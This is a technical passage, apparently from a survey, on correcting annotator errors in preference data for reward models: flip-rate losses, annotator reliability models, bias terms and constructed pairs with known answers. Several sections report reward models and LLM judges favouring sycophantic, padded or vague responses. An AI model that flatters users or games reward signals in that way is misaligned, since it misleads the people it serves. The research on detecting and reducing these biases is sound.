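Label smoothing, a common way to handle doubtful labels, trains the reward model towards, say, a 90% chance that annotators prefer the chosen response instead of 100%. On average, this has the same effect as flipping 10% of labels at random. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that smoothing reduced the effects of noisy labels, as did reversing labels in the 20% of comparisons with the weakest preferences. It also reports that standard methods for noisy labels are poorly suited to preferences because they typically ignore the content of each example. Smoothing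 can prevent the reward model from becoming overconfident, but it cannot correct the error when most annotators favour the wrong response.

*SeaPO* (2025) uses "error amplification", the method closest in name to inflation. It inserts errors into responses and leaves the labels unchanged. The response with inserted errors is worse by design, so the correct answer is preserved, as it is in grammar correction.

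### What a transfer assumes

Four premises have to hold before a small sample of preference errors can do what the annotated essays did.

- The errors follow few enough parameters to estimate from that sample.
- Cheap comparisons with known answers resemble the ones the reward model will face.
- The labels in the small sample deserve trust.
- Error patterns stay stable across annotators and as models change.

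Some evidence on the number of parameters is encouraging. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 24 features to describe 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH and estimated how each feature affected annotators' choices. Most of the estimates were only weakly correlated with one another, which suggests that 15,000 comparisons were enough to separate those features, but other features were too entangled to estimate individually. The analysis shows that a short list of features can describe much about annotators' choices, but it had no trusted labels for distinguishing errors from sound preferences.

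Features can also interact. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four extra features: response length, signs of refusal, toxicity, and similarity to the prompt. ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5, rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. The individual features had weak effects, but their interactions influenced what the models learned. If annotation errors also depend on interactions, the number of parameters needed to model them grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty-four features form 276 pairs, and a few hundred trusted labels could not measure an interaction for each.

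Leaving a feature out also weakens the correction. Ferrara and colleagues trained language models on labels with known biases towards names coded by gender and race. Their method removed 81–95% of the resulting shift when they declared both features. When they declared only one, the other bias stayed in the model and the method removed less of the declared one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a related problem, in which correcting one bias, such as length, redirects optimisation towards another, such as sycophancy or confident wording.

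*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that estimating tables of flip rates can be brittle in reward modelling because the rates are mathematically hard to identify accurately when responses vary in so many ways. The two-rate table in the length example avoids this difficulty only because the single relevant feature is known in advance.

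The closest experiment to a direct test is in *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used a small set of clean labels to estimate flip rates and then trained reward models on a larger noisy set. Its labels mark single responses as good or bad rather than comparing responses. For each response, a small network predicts two flip rates, one for good responses marked bad and one for bad responses marked good. Training adjusts the network until the labels it recovers match the clean labels on similar responses.

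Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training data clean and corrupted the rest. The table gives R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the reward model explains. A negative value means the model predicts those labels worse than always guessing their average would.

| Treatment of the noisy labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
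| One flip rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Flip rates predicted for each response | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Using a single flip rate gave between a quarter and just over half of the full method's improvement. On UltraFeedback, the gains from adding clean labels levelled off at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data, much as 100 annotated essays had been enough for articles and prepositions. Both results fit the premise that a small sample can capture the errors.

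However, the errors were artificial, and their design favoured this outcome. The probability of flipping each label depended on the score that another reward model gave the response, so error rates that varied by response were bound to fit better than a single rate. The variation also followed one quantity that a similar network could learn, whereas human errors may depend on many things at once. The experiment shows that the estimation works when its premise holds, but does not test whether the premise holds for people.

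### Do the errors stay the same?

Error statistics are useful only if they still describe the annotators when the developer applies them. Suppose the annotators in the length example read the responses, but a new group listens to them instead and errs only 30% of the time when the shorter response is better. With the same content estimate of 0.70, a vote for the longer response should lower the probability that the shorter one is better to 0.44. The old table gives 0.61, so the corrector would reverse a vote that is probably right.

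*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) suggests that changing the format of responses can change some annotator biases but not others. In a controlled experiment with text and audio versions, people who listened were less sensitive to response length than people who read, but both groups showed a similar recency bias, a tendency for the order of presentation to affect their choices.

*Reward Bias Substitution* notes that a preference for longer responses recurs across several projects that collected human labels. The direction of this bias is therefore easier to predict than its size. Other preferences vary more between datasets. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) found that educational content and clear sections were the strongest positive predictors of a response being chosen in Anthropic-HH, while a tone of surprise was the strongest in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The two datasets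 also differ in their prompts and in how votes were collected, and some of these preferences are presumably sound. The contrast therefore only warns that labeling errors may also vary between datasets.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 comparisons in the MultiPref dataset on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these comparisons. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and one group called a tie on the other 14.4%. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons.

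These figures show that the choice of annotators changes many individual labels, but they do not show whether the groups err on different features. If they do, one group's error statistics would be misleading for another. Someone could test this with the same data by measuring how far crowdworkers depart from experts on each feature, then repeating the measurement on new groups. Disagreements among the experts would limit the test's precision.

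In grammar correction, priors from other first-language groups still gave most of the gain, partly because every group usually chose the right word. This shared tendency to be right is weaker in preference labels. When annotators can be wrong more than half the time on one kind of comparison, a corrector depends on the part of the table most likely to differ between groups.

Machine annotators' biases also differ between models. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found a stronger length bias in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 than in the 70-billion-parameter version, whose results resembled those of GPT-4. Newer models vary too. Jha showed three language models the same comparisons with the responses in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 44.6% of comparisons for one model from the Qwen family and 24.5% for another. Changing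 only the output format changed one judge's verdict on more than half of 500 comparisons. A developer who replaces a judge, or even just changes its output format, would need to measure its errors again.

Switching to a new model in training can change the label errors even if the annotation procedure stays the same. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes this for automatic labels on the steps of a worked solution, where a model continues from a step and the results are used to judge whether that step was correct. A step can be mislabeled as correct if the model corrects the mistake later, or as incorrect if the model fails at a later step.

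Something similar may happen with human annotators. As models improve, obvious mistakes become rarer and the remaining ones are harder to notice, so annotators may miss them more often than error rates measured on an older model's responses indicate. None of these studies tested this in people. A developer could check for it by having trusted annotators label a new sample of comparisons for each new model. This would add a repeated cost that the annotated essays didn't have, because they were collected only once.

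## Correcting for estimated annotator errors

A developer who knows how often annotators err can correct each label before training, or keep the labels and change the training loss so that the errors cancel out on average. Both methods depend on accurate error statistics.

### One flip rate

Suppose every label has the same probability ε of being reversed. Let m be the margin in favour of the response that the annotator chose, and ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) the usual loss. The loss on the reversed label is then ℓ(−m), and the corrected loss is

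[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why this works, suppose response 1 is better and the margin in its favour is m₁. With probability 1 − ε the annotator chooses response 1, so m = m₁ in the formula. With probability ε the annotator chooses response 2, so m = −m₁. When we average the two cases, the terms in ℓ(−m₁) cancel, and ℓ(m₁) has a weight of [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The expected loss is therefore the loss on the correct label.

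Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues derived this correction for ordinary classifiers in 2013. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) applied it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's score is proportional to the log of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the original model. The correction works the same way for an ordinary reward model.

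Because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the corrected loss simplifies to ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε). The second term lowers the loss as the margin widens, which offsets the shrinkage that random errors cause. Label smoothing has the opposite effect because its loss, ℓ(m) + εm, penalises wide margins. The table shows the effect of each loss when error-free annotators would choose a response 90% of the time and a flip rate of 25% has reduced this to 70%.

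| Loss | Fitted probability | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70% | 0.85 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.25 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Corrected, ε = 0.25 | 90% | 2.20 |

In general, the corrected loss is lowest where σ(m) = (p_observed − ε) / (1 − 2ε), which is the formula for random error solved for the error-free probability. Guessing ε too low is fairly harmless. A developer who assumed 15% in this example would get a probability of 79%, which is still closer to the error-free probability than the observed 70%. A developer who assumed 35% would get 117%, which no margin can produce, so training would keep widening the margin. The margin also keeps widening if a model memorises a comparison that has only one label, because the corrected loss has no lower limit.

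One way to avoid this is to apply the usual loss to the probability that the annotator gives the recorded label, ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m). This loss cannot fall below zero. Its average differs from the loss on correct labels, so Chowdhury and colleagues reject it as biased, but with enough data and the right ε, both losses are lowest at the same margin.

They also prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. For n comparisons and d parameters, the limit grows in proportion to

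√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε).

Keeping the error bound constant takes four times as many comparisons when 25% of labels are flipped as when none are, and 25 times as many when 40% are. The proof covers a simplified model whose scores are linear in its parameters, and it assumes that the developer knows the flip rate, ε. In practice, the researchers tuned ε by cross-validation.

"Provably Robust DPO: Aligning Language Models with Noisy Feedback" reports experiments with randomly flipped labels in a film-review task and in Anthropic-HH. Plain DPO reportedly got much worse at high flip rates, and the corrected loss held up better than plain DPO or label smoothing. The correction assumes errors of exactly this simulated form, but Anthropic-HH also contains its annotators' own errors, which may not take that form.

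### Two flip rates, and what they cost to measure

Correcting with a single flip rate increases the bias in the length example. The overall error rate there is 35%, but when the shorter response is better, annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. The formula changes this 60% to (0.60 − 0.35)/0.30, or 83%, and the margin in favour of the worse response rises from 0.41 to 1.6.

The remedy is to order each pair by the suspected feature, here as "longer" and "shorter" instead of "response 1" and "response 2", and to use a separate flip rate for each case. If the longer response is better in a share t of some group of comparisons, annotators choose it with probability 0.9t + 0.6(1 − t). Solving for t gives

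true share = (observed share − 0.6) / 0.3.

An observed share of 60% now becomes 0%, and 90% becomes 100%. The training loss changes similarly. A vote for the longer response contributes 4/3 of the loss on that label minus 1/3 of the loss on the reverse label. A vote for the shorter response, which is rarer and more informative, contributes three times the loss on that label minus twice the loss on the reverse label.

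The divisor, 0.3, is one minus the sum of the two flip rates. Dividing by it multiplies the standard error of the observed share by 3.3 and the variance by about 11, so the developer needs about 11 times as many cheap labels to restore the original precision. If annotators always chose the longer response, the flip rates would be 0% and 100%, the divisor would be zero, and no number of labels would help.

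A developer may be able to afford eleven times as many cheap labels, but still has to estimate the flip rates from trusted labels. With 100 trusted labels on comparisons where the shorter response is better, the standard error of the 60% flip rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.05. Suppose annotators choose the longer response in 75% of a large group of comparisons, when it is actually better in 50%. A developer who measured the flip rate as 55% would calculate 57% instead of 50%, and one who measured 65% would calculate 40%. If the 10% flip rate is also estimated from 100 trusted labels, the calculated share has a standard error of about 0.10, however many cheap labels the developer collects.

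The developer could have estimated the true share directly from those 200 trusted labels, with a standard error of only 0.035, if they had been a random sample from the same group. The correction is therefore useful mainly for comparisons that the trusted labels do not cover. Suppose the cheap labels span 50 topics. Four trusted labels per topic give a standard error of about 0.25 for each topic's share, whereas flip rates estimated from all 200 apply to every topic, provided annotators favour length equally in all of them. The grammar correction method similarly used one confusion matrix for every sentence.

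Checking that condition requires more trusted labels. The developer would need about 2,000 to measure the 60% rate separately for each of ten kinds of comparison with the same precision.

### Annotators with different error rates

Error rates can also differ between people. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe each annotator with a single number, the probability η of judging a comparison carefully instead of guessing at random. Half of the random guesses are right, so the flip rate is (1 − η)/2. For example, an annotator who is careful 70% of the time has a flip rate of 15%. They argue that checking annotators against an expert works poorly when tastes legitimately differ, and propose checking whether each annotator's answers are consistent with one another. This check can detect carelessness but not bias, because an annotator who always picks the longer response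 is perfectly consistent.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate a separate confusion matrix for each observer when nobody knows the right answers. The method needs several verdicts per item and alternates between two steps:

- Given the current confusion matrices, calculate the probability of each possible true answer for every item.
- Given those probabilities, recalculate how often each observer gives each verdict for each true answer.

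Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time prefers response 1, and two who are each right 60% of the time prefer response 2. If both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that response 1 is better are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or four to one, although a majority vote would choose response 2.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to real human disagreements in MultiPref, which has 227 annotators. With ties as a third verdict, each annotator's matrix has six free parameters, estimated from an average of about 184 verdicts per annotator. A few annotators received low reliability scores only because they had very little data. The method labeled 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when all annotators counted equally. The researchers dropped the ties and gave more weight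 to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed.

They then trained Meta's Llama 3 8B with DPO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a model's responses beat those of a reference model, with an adjustment for length.

| Training data for DPO | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| All annotators count equally | 35.6% |
| Same, without the comparisons annotators felt least sure of | 36.1% |
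| Reliability weights only | 35.8% |
| Inferred preferences only | 37.5% |
| Inferred preferences and reliability weights | 38.3% |

Most of the gain came from the inferred preferences, and dropping low-confidence comparisons did not reproduce it. On Arena-Hard, a test with harder questions, the full method raised the Llama model's win rate from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered a Qwen model's from 78.2% to 77.1%. The researchers did not check the inferred preferences against trusted labels, so it is unknown how many are correct.

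A confusion matrix cannot describe an annotator who is reliable on obvious comparisons and unreliable on close ones, because its error rates are the same for both. The alternative is to multiply the margin m by a coefficient α for each annotator, so that the probability of choosing response 1 is σ(αm). With α = 0.5, an annotator chooses the better response 75% of the time when the margin is 2.2 and 95% of the time when it is 6. With a flip rate of 20% instead, the figures are 74% and 80%.

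The coefficient can also be negative. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) estimate it together with the reward model, and a negative value makes a consistently wrong annotator's labels useful. They tested this with simulated annotators who compared the movements of simulated robots. When one of four annotators always favoured the worse movement, their robot pushed an object into a hole in about 85% of attempts, while the success rate of a standard method that trusted all annotators equally stayed near zero. Each annotator labelled different pairs, so the method did not need several annotators to label the same pair, as Dawid and Skene's does.

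The labels alone do not determine which annotators are reversed, because changing the sign of every score and every coefficient leaves the predicted choices the same. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by starting all scores at zero and trusting all annotators equally, so that the majority determines the direction of the first training step. They tested every mixture of reliable, random and reversed annotators in a group of ten. When the reliable annotators outnumbered the reversed ones, training found the right direction about 99% of the time. With equal numbers it did little better than chance, and with a reversed majority it learned the opposite of the intended reward.

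### When annotators make the same mistakes

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the true answer. A shared preference for length breaks this assumption. With enough annotators per comparison, the consensus in the length example favours the longer response almost every time. The biased annotators agree with that consensus in 75% of comparisons, but a new annotator who ignores length and is right 90% of the time would agree with it in only 50%. The method would therefore rate the most accurate annotator as no better than chance.

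A single coefficient per annotator does not solve the problem either. The biased annotators are right 90% of the time when the longer response is better, which requires a positive coefficient, and 40% of the time when the shorter response is better, which requires a negative coefficient.

Annotators who share a bias also provide less evidence than their number suggests, even if they never communicate. In the length example, any two of them are more likely to err on the same comparisons, which gives their errors a correlation ρ of 0.27. In terms of the precision of their average error rate, n such annotators are worth

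n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten are worth 2.9, and no number of them is worth more than 1/ρ, or 3.6.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for language models acting as judges. They made ten judges by giving each of five small open models two prompts, then compared the verdicts with reference labels on 1,133 comparisons from RewardBench. The average correlation between errors was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. In one category of prompts, a test that treated all the votes as independent showed a significant difference in 28% of resampled panels where a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

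Better judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 of these comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. When two judges with this accuracy agree, the odds that they are right are 132 to one if their errors are independent, but about 19 to one if the correlation is 0.56. A developer who assumed independence would train the reward model with far too much confidence in these labels.

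Judges from different companies made errors about as correlated as those of three Gemini models from Google, so mixing companies did not help. Mixing frontier judges with small open ones reduced the correlation, and eleven mixed judges were equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. But their majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone, because the added judges were less accurate.

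Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small trusted set and using that set to choose a voting rule. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, their selection procedure chose an ordinary majority vote every time, so the trusted set served as a safeguard but did not lead to a better rule.

### Flip rates for individual comparisons

The flip rate could differ for every comparison, as *CleanRM* assumes it does for single responses. *When Human Preferences Flip* proposes a loss that allows for this.

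In the corrected loss, the weight 1/(1 − 2ε) then varies from one comparison to the next. A comparison with a flip rate of 10% gets a weight of 1.25, and one with a flip rate of 45% gets a weight of 10. The least informative labels therefore have the most influence on any single training run, even though their effects cancel out on average. A developer may prefer to cap the weights or drop comparisons with high flip rates, which introduces some bias but makes training more stable.

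Predicting the error rate for a comparison can also be as hard as predicting the true preference. In the length example, the rate depends on which response is better, so anyone who knew the rate for a particular comparison would already know the right answer. Example-dependent rates are more useful when they depend on something that can be observed without knowing the answer, such as the length of the text, the difficulty of the subject or the time of day the annotator worked.

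A developer can trust labels less where a bias seems likely by lowering α for those comparisons. This limits the damage but does not correct the labels. When most annotators choose the worse response, training with any positive α still favours that response, and setting α = 0 discards the comparison.

### A bias term left out of the score

A comparison model can keep annotator bias in a term of its own, much as the grammar classifier did with its adapted prior:

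log-odds of choosing response 1 = margin + β × (feature of response 1 − feature of response 2).

For length bias, the feature might be the number of words, and β would then measure how strongly annotators prefer length for its own sake. This β is unrelated to the one that measured the strength of optimisation. The developer fits the reward model and the bias term together, then scores new responses with the reward model alone.

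In the length example, the uncorrected margins in favour of the longer response are 2.20 when it is better and 0.41 when it is worse. The feature is 1 for the longer response and 0 for the shorter one. Choosing β so that the remaining margins average zero gives β = 1.30 and leaves margins of +0.90 and −0.90. The reward model now ranks every pair correctly, although the annotators' errors did not have the additive form that the bias term assumes.

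This correction used no trusted labels. It relied instead on the assumption that longer responses are no better on average, which is true by construction in the example. Some such assumption is necessary because a reward model can also detect length, and the labels alone do not determine how much of the length effect belongs in β rather than in the reward model.

If longer responses really are better, the bias term removes part of the true preference. Suppose unbiased annotators produced the same labels, choosing the longer response 90% of the time in half of the comparisons, where it was much better, and 60% of the time in the other half, where it was slightly better. The same calculation would give β = 1.30 and margins of +0.90 and −0.90, but this time the correction would reverse the correct preference in the second half.

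The best-known methods that fit a bias term and then drop it are used in evaluation. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval (Dubois et al., 2024) fits a regression with a term for the difference in length, then calculates the win rate as if that difference were zero. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes, has a "style control" option that adds length and formatting terms to its Bradley–Terry model, then leaves them out when ranking the language models by estimated strength. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) applies the idea to a trained reward model by estimating how its scores rise with length and subtracting that trend.

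Huang and colleagues' results show how much a length term can matter. They also trained a Qwen model with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the original model's probabilities. Their reliability method raised its ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 69.1% to 85.4%, a gain of 16.3 points, but raised its length-controlled win rate only from 73.1% to 80.1%, a gain of 7.0 points. If the length term captures only bias, more than half of the apparent improvement came from longer responses. If some of the added length was useful to readers, the smaller figure understates the improvement. For the Llama model trained with DPO, length control instead increased the gain, from 1.2 points to 2.8.

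### Dropping labels that contradict their neighbours

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* proposes SelectiveRM as an alternative to estimated flip rates, which it describes as brittle. SelectiveRM tries to identify bad labels by comparing each one with the model's predictions for similar responses. Like *CleanRM*, it works with labels that mark single responses as good or bad.

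The method uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for finding the cheapest way to match two sets of items. One set contains the annotators' labels and the other the reward model's current predictions. The cost of matching a label on one response to a prediction for another is

(distance between the two responses)² + loss between the label and the prediction,

where the distance is between numerical representations of the texts' meaning. A "bad" label on a response is expensive to match if the model predicts that all similar responses are good. SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share of the labels, leaves out the most expensive ones, and trains the reward model on the rest. It then repeats the matching with the new predictions.

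The developer still has to decide what share of the labels to leave out. The researchers set it with Cleanlab, a program that estimates how many labels in a dataset are wrong, and performance was best when the share was close to the true error rate. SelectiveRM therefore still requires an estimate, but of a single number instead of a table of flip rates.

That number can be misleading. Cleanlab flagged 3.6% of labels in HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, and 39% in Anthropic-HH. The researchers count 321,600 samples in Anthropic-HH, about twice its number of comparisons, which suggests that they treated each chosen response as good and each rejected one as bad. But a rejected response may be good and merely lose to a better one, so many of the flagged labels are probably not errors.

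In the main experiment, the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels at random and left the test labels clean. The table gives R² on the test labels for some of the 17 methods they compared.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| F-correction, which estimates one table of flip rates | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| CSGN, which models how each label arose | 0.222 | 0.436 | 0.738 |
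| ILDE, the best rival, which softens doubtful labels | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Every method based on flip rates did better than no correction, so the estimates were not brittle enough to make correction harmful. But F-correction gained little, even though a table of two flip rates describes these simulated errors exactly. Its weak result must come from estimating the table or training with it, which gives the objection some support. SelectiveRM beat the next best method clearly on HelpSteer and narrowly on UltraFeedback.

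Leaving out labels that were hard to match helped slightly more than using the similarity between responses. On HelpSteer, matching every label without using similarity gave an R² of 0.123. Adding similarity raised this to 0.259, leaving out the hard-to-match labels instead raised it to 0.279, and doing both raised it to 0.308. The researchers also trained language models with the resulting reward models and had DeepSeek-V3 judge whether their responses to harmful requests were safe. For a Qwen model, the safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on one test and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another.

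The paper presents SelectiveRM as a method for errors that depend on a response's content, but in these tests the chance that a label was flipped depended at most on whether the correct label was good or bad. Errors scattered at random are easy to recognise because most nearby labels are right. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail when errors form a systematic pattern that looks like a genuine preference. In the length example, 60% of the labels are wrong wherever the shorter response is better, so a version of SelectiveRM for comparisons would leave out the correct labels there because they contradict their neighbours.

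## Constructed pairs with known answers

Label correction starts from judgments that may be wrong. A developer can instead build pairs in which the better response is already known. For example, if someone deletes a step from the argument in a sound response, the original is better than the damaged copy, so no annotator has to compare them.

Deleting that step simulates a mistake by the model. Wu, Chowdhury and colleagues, and Pan and colleagues instead simulated mistakes by the annotator by reversing some of the labels and leaving the responses unchanged. Reversed labels are useful for testing a correction method but make the training data worse. Damaging a response leaves the label correct, so the pair can go straight into training, and developers who construct data for reward models mostly use this approach.

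These pairs serve the same purpose as native text did in grammar correction, providing easily obtained data with known answers. No large natural collection of comparisons has reliable answers, but developers can construct their own pairs because deliberately making a response worse is much easier than judging one.

Constructed pairs could correct the bias in the length example, where the longer response gets three of every five votes even when the shorter one is better. Suppose the developer pads some good responses with repetition and adds pairs in which the unpadded version wins. One such pair for every five real comparisons where the shorter response is better would tie the votes at three each, and any more would put the shorter response ahead. This works only if the reward model treats padded responses and naturally long ones alike. If it distinguishes them, it will learn to penalise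 padding but still favour the longer response everywhere else.

### Rewriting one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs that differ mainly in one feature, first to measure the biases of reward models and then to reduce them. They chose five features common in text written by language models: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones).

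They used 100 questions for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, these came from Chatbot Arena. Sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so the researchers generated questions such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness they used research questions about language technology, where an unspecific answer is clearly a fault. GPT-4o then wrote three versions of each answer:

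1. An ordinary answer.
2. A rewrite of the first version with more of the feature.
3. A rewrite of the second version with the feature taken out again.

The test pair consists of the second and third versions because both are rewrites. A language model told to change only the jargon will usually change other things too, so comparing the first version with the second would mix those accidental changes with the effect of the jargon.

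Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the human verdict. Paid participants did this for four features, and the researchers themselves for vagueness, because the questions needed expertise. The study then used two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the model and the human majority disagree:

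miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|,

where mᵢ is 1 if the model prefers the version with the feature in pair i and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ is the same for the human majority. (This is a different quantity from the calibration of probabilities.) A good model would have the same skew as people, which need not be zero or 50%. Matching their skew is not enough, however, since a model could prefer jargon as often as people do but in different pairs.

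The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the public Skywork collection. On average, these models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. The models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with people on more than half of those pairs. They also preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people did so about as often, so this preference was not an error. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Three language models acting as judges preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

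Some of this disagreement reflects uncertainty among the human judges. The study's agreement score counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one split as 2/3. Three people choosing at random would average between 0.71 and 0.75, depending on how often they called a tie. The human judges averaged 0.72 for length and 0.74 for sycophancy, compared with 0.86 for vagueness. Their overall lean against padding is still informative, but their majority verdict on a single pair about length or sycophancy is weak evidence. A model's disagreement with that verdict is therefore weak evidence too.

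To trace these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one response was a list, it was the preferred response 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that reward models may exaggerate modest imbalances in their training data. The jargon result may have a simpler explanation, since the models scored the response with jargon higher in 47.5% of the constructed pairs, no more often than it was preferred in the training data. Technical terms in natural responses may often come with real expertise, and a rewrite that adds only the terms would not give that reason to prefer it.

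### Training against the features

The researchers then made new training pairs from comparisons in the Skywork data where neither response had the feature, so the feature could not have influenced the original verdict. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response to add the feature, and the chosen response remained the winner. The researchers fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For the structure and jargon features, they also added 250 ordinary conversations.

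The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

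Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and all of that fall came from vagueness and jargon. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. One round of training on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each, lowered the skew to 45.2% for length, about 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness. It also lowered the RewardBench score by around 0.9%.

The result for structure points to a weakness in the method. People liked lists as much as the models did, so training on pairs that treated lists as a flaw pushed the models away from people's preferences. Deleting a necessary step from an argument makes it worse by any standard, but turning prose into a list can improve it, so the developer has only assumed the answer for such pairs. People judged 100 pairs per feature, and these judgments serve as a small trusted sample that shows which features people consider flaws.

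### Inserted bugs and answers to the wrong question

Two projects from 2024 established the use of inserted flaws. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a language model that reviews code. Contractors took programs written by ChatGPT, inserted subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic with reinforcement learning.

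The inserted bug made the critiques easier to judge. When contractors rated a critique of an unaltered program, they had to work out whether its complaints were right and whether it missed anything serious. With a known bug, they could check whether the critique mentioned it, and they agreed with one another more often. Critics trained without the altered programs did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 did the grading in that comparison.

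Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, had a language model produce the flawed responses. The model answered a user's instruction, then wrote a similar but different instruction and answered that one too. The second answer is fluent and competent but responds to the wrong request, so it counts as the worse answer to the original instruction. An evaluator (a language model that reasons in writing before giving a verdict) then judged each pair 15 times. The researchers kept one judgment that picked the known winner, or discarded the pair if none did. They trained the evaluator on the kept judgments and repeated the process.

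After five rounds, the evaluator's RewardBench accuracy had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same procedure with human labels from HelpSteer2 reached 87.0%. When the researchers instead asked a model directly for a bad response, one round of training on those pairs gave 80.7%, compared with 83.8% for pairs that used answers to altered instructions. Deliberately bad responses may have flaws that are too obvious for an evaluator to learn much from them.

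### Errors in reasoning steps

Later work has focused on process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution instead of the whole response. Labeling steps is especially laborious because someone has to find the first wrong one. To build a test for these models, *PRMBench* (2025) gives a language model a correct solution and asks it to introduce a named type of error, such as a redundant step.

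*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) makes the known answer more certain by starting with formal logic. A program builds a chain of deductions and verifies every step. It then corrupts one step, for example by applying a rule backwards, and recomputes the later steps as if the corrupted one were true. For most kinds of error, it also checks that the corrupted conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps. Both chains are then put into ordinary language with the same names and setting. The kind of error depends on the rule used at that step, whereas a confusion matrix has fixed error rates.

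Reward models trained on these chains chose the best of eight solutions to logic problems. Average accuracy rose from 0.528 to 0.591 for a Llama model's solutions and from 0.567 to 0.615 for a Qwen model's. The best rival reward models, trained on other reasoning data, reached 0.575 and 0.610, so the advantage is small for the Qwen model's solutions. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the range of errors that language models make.

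### New pairs from old ones

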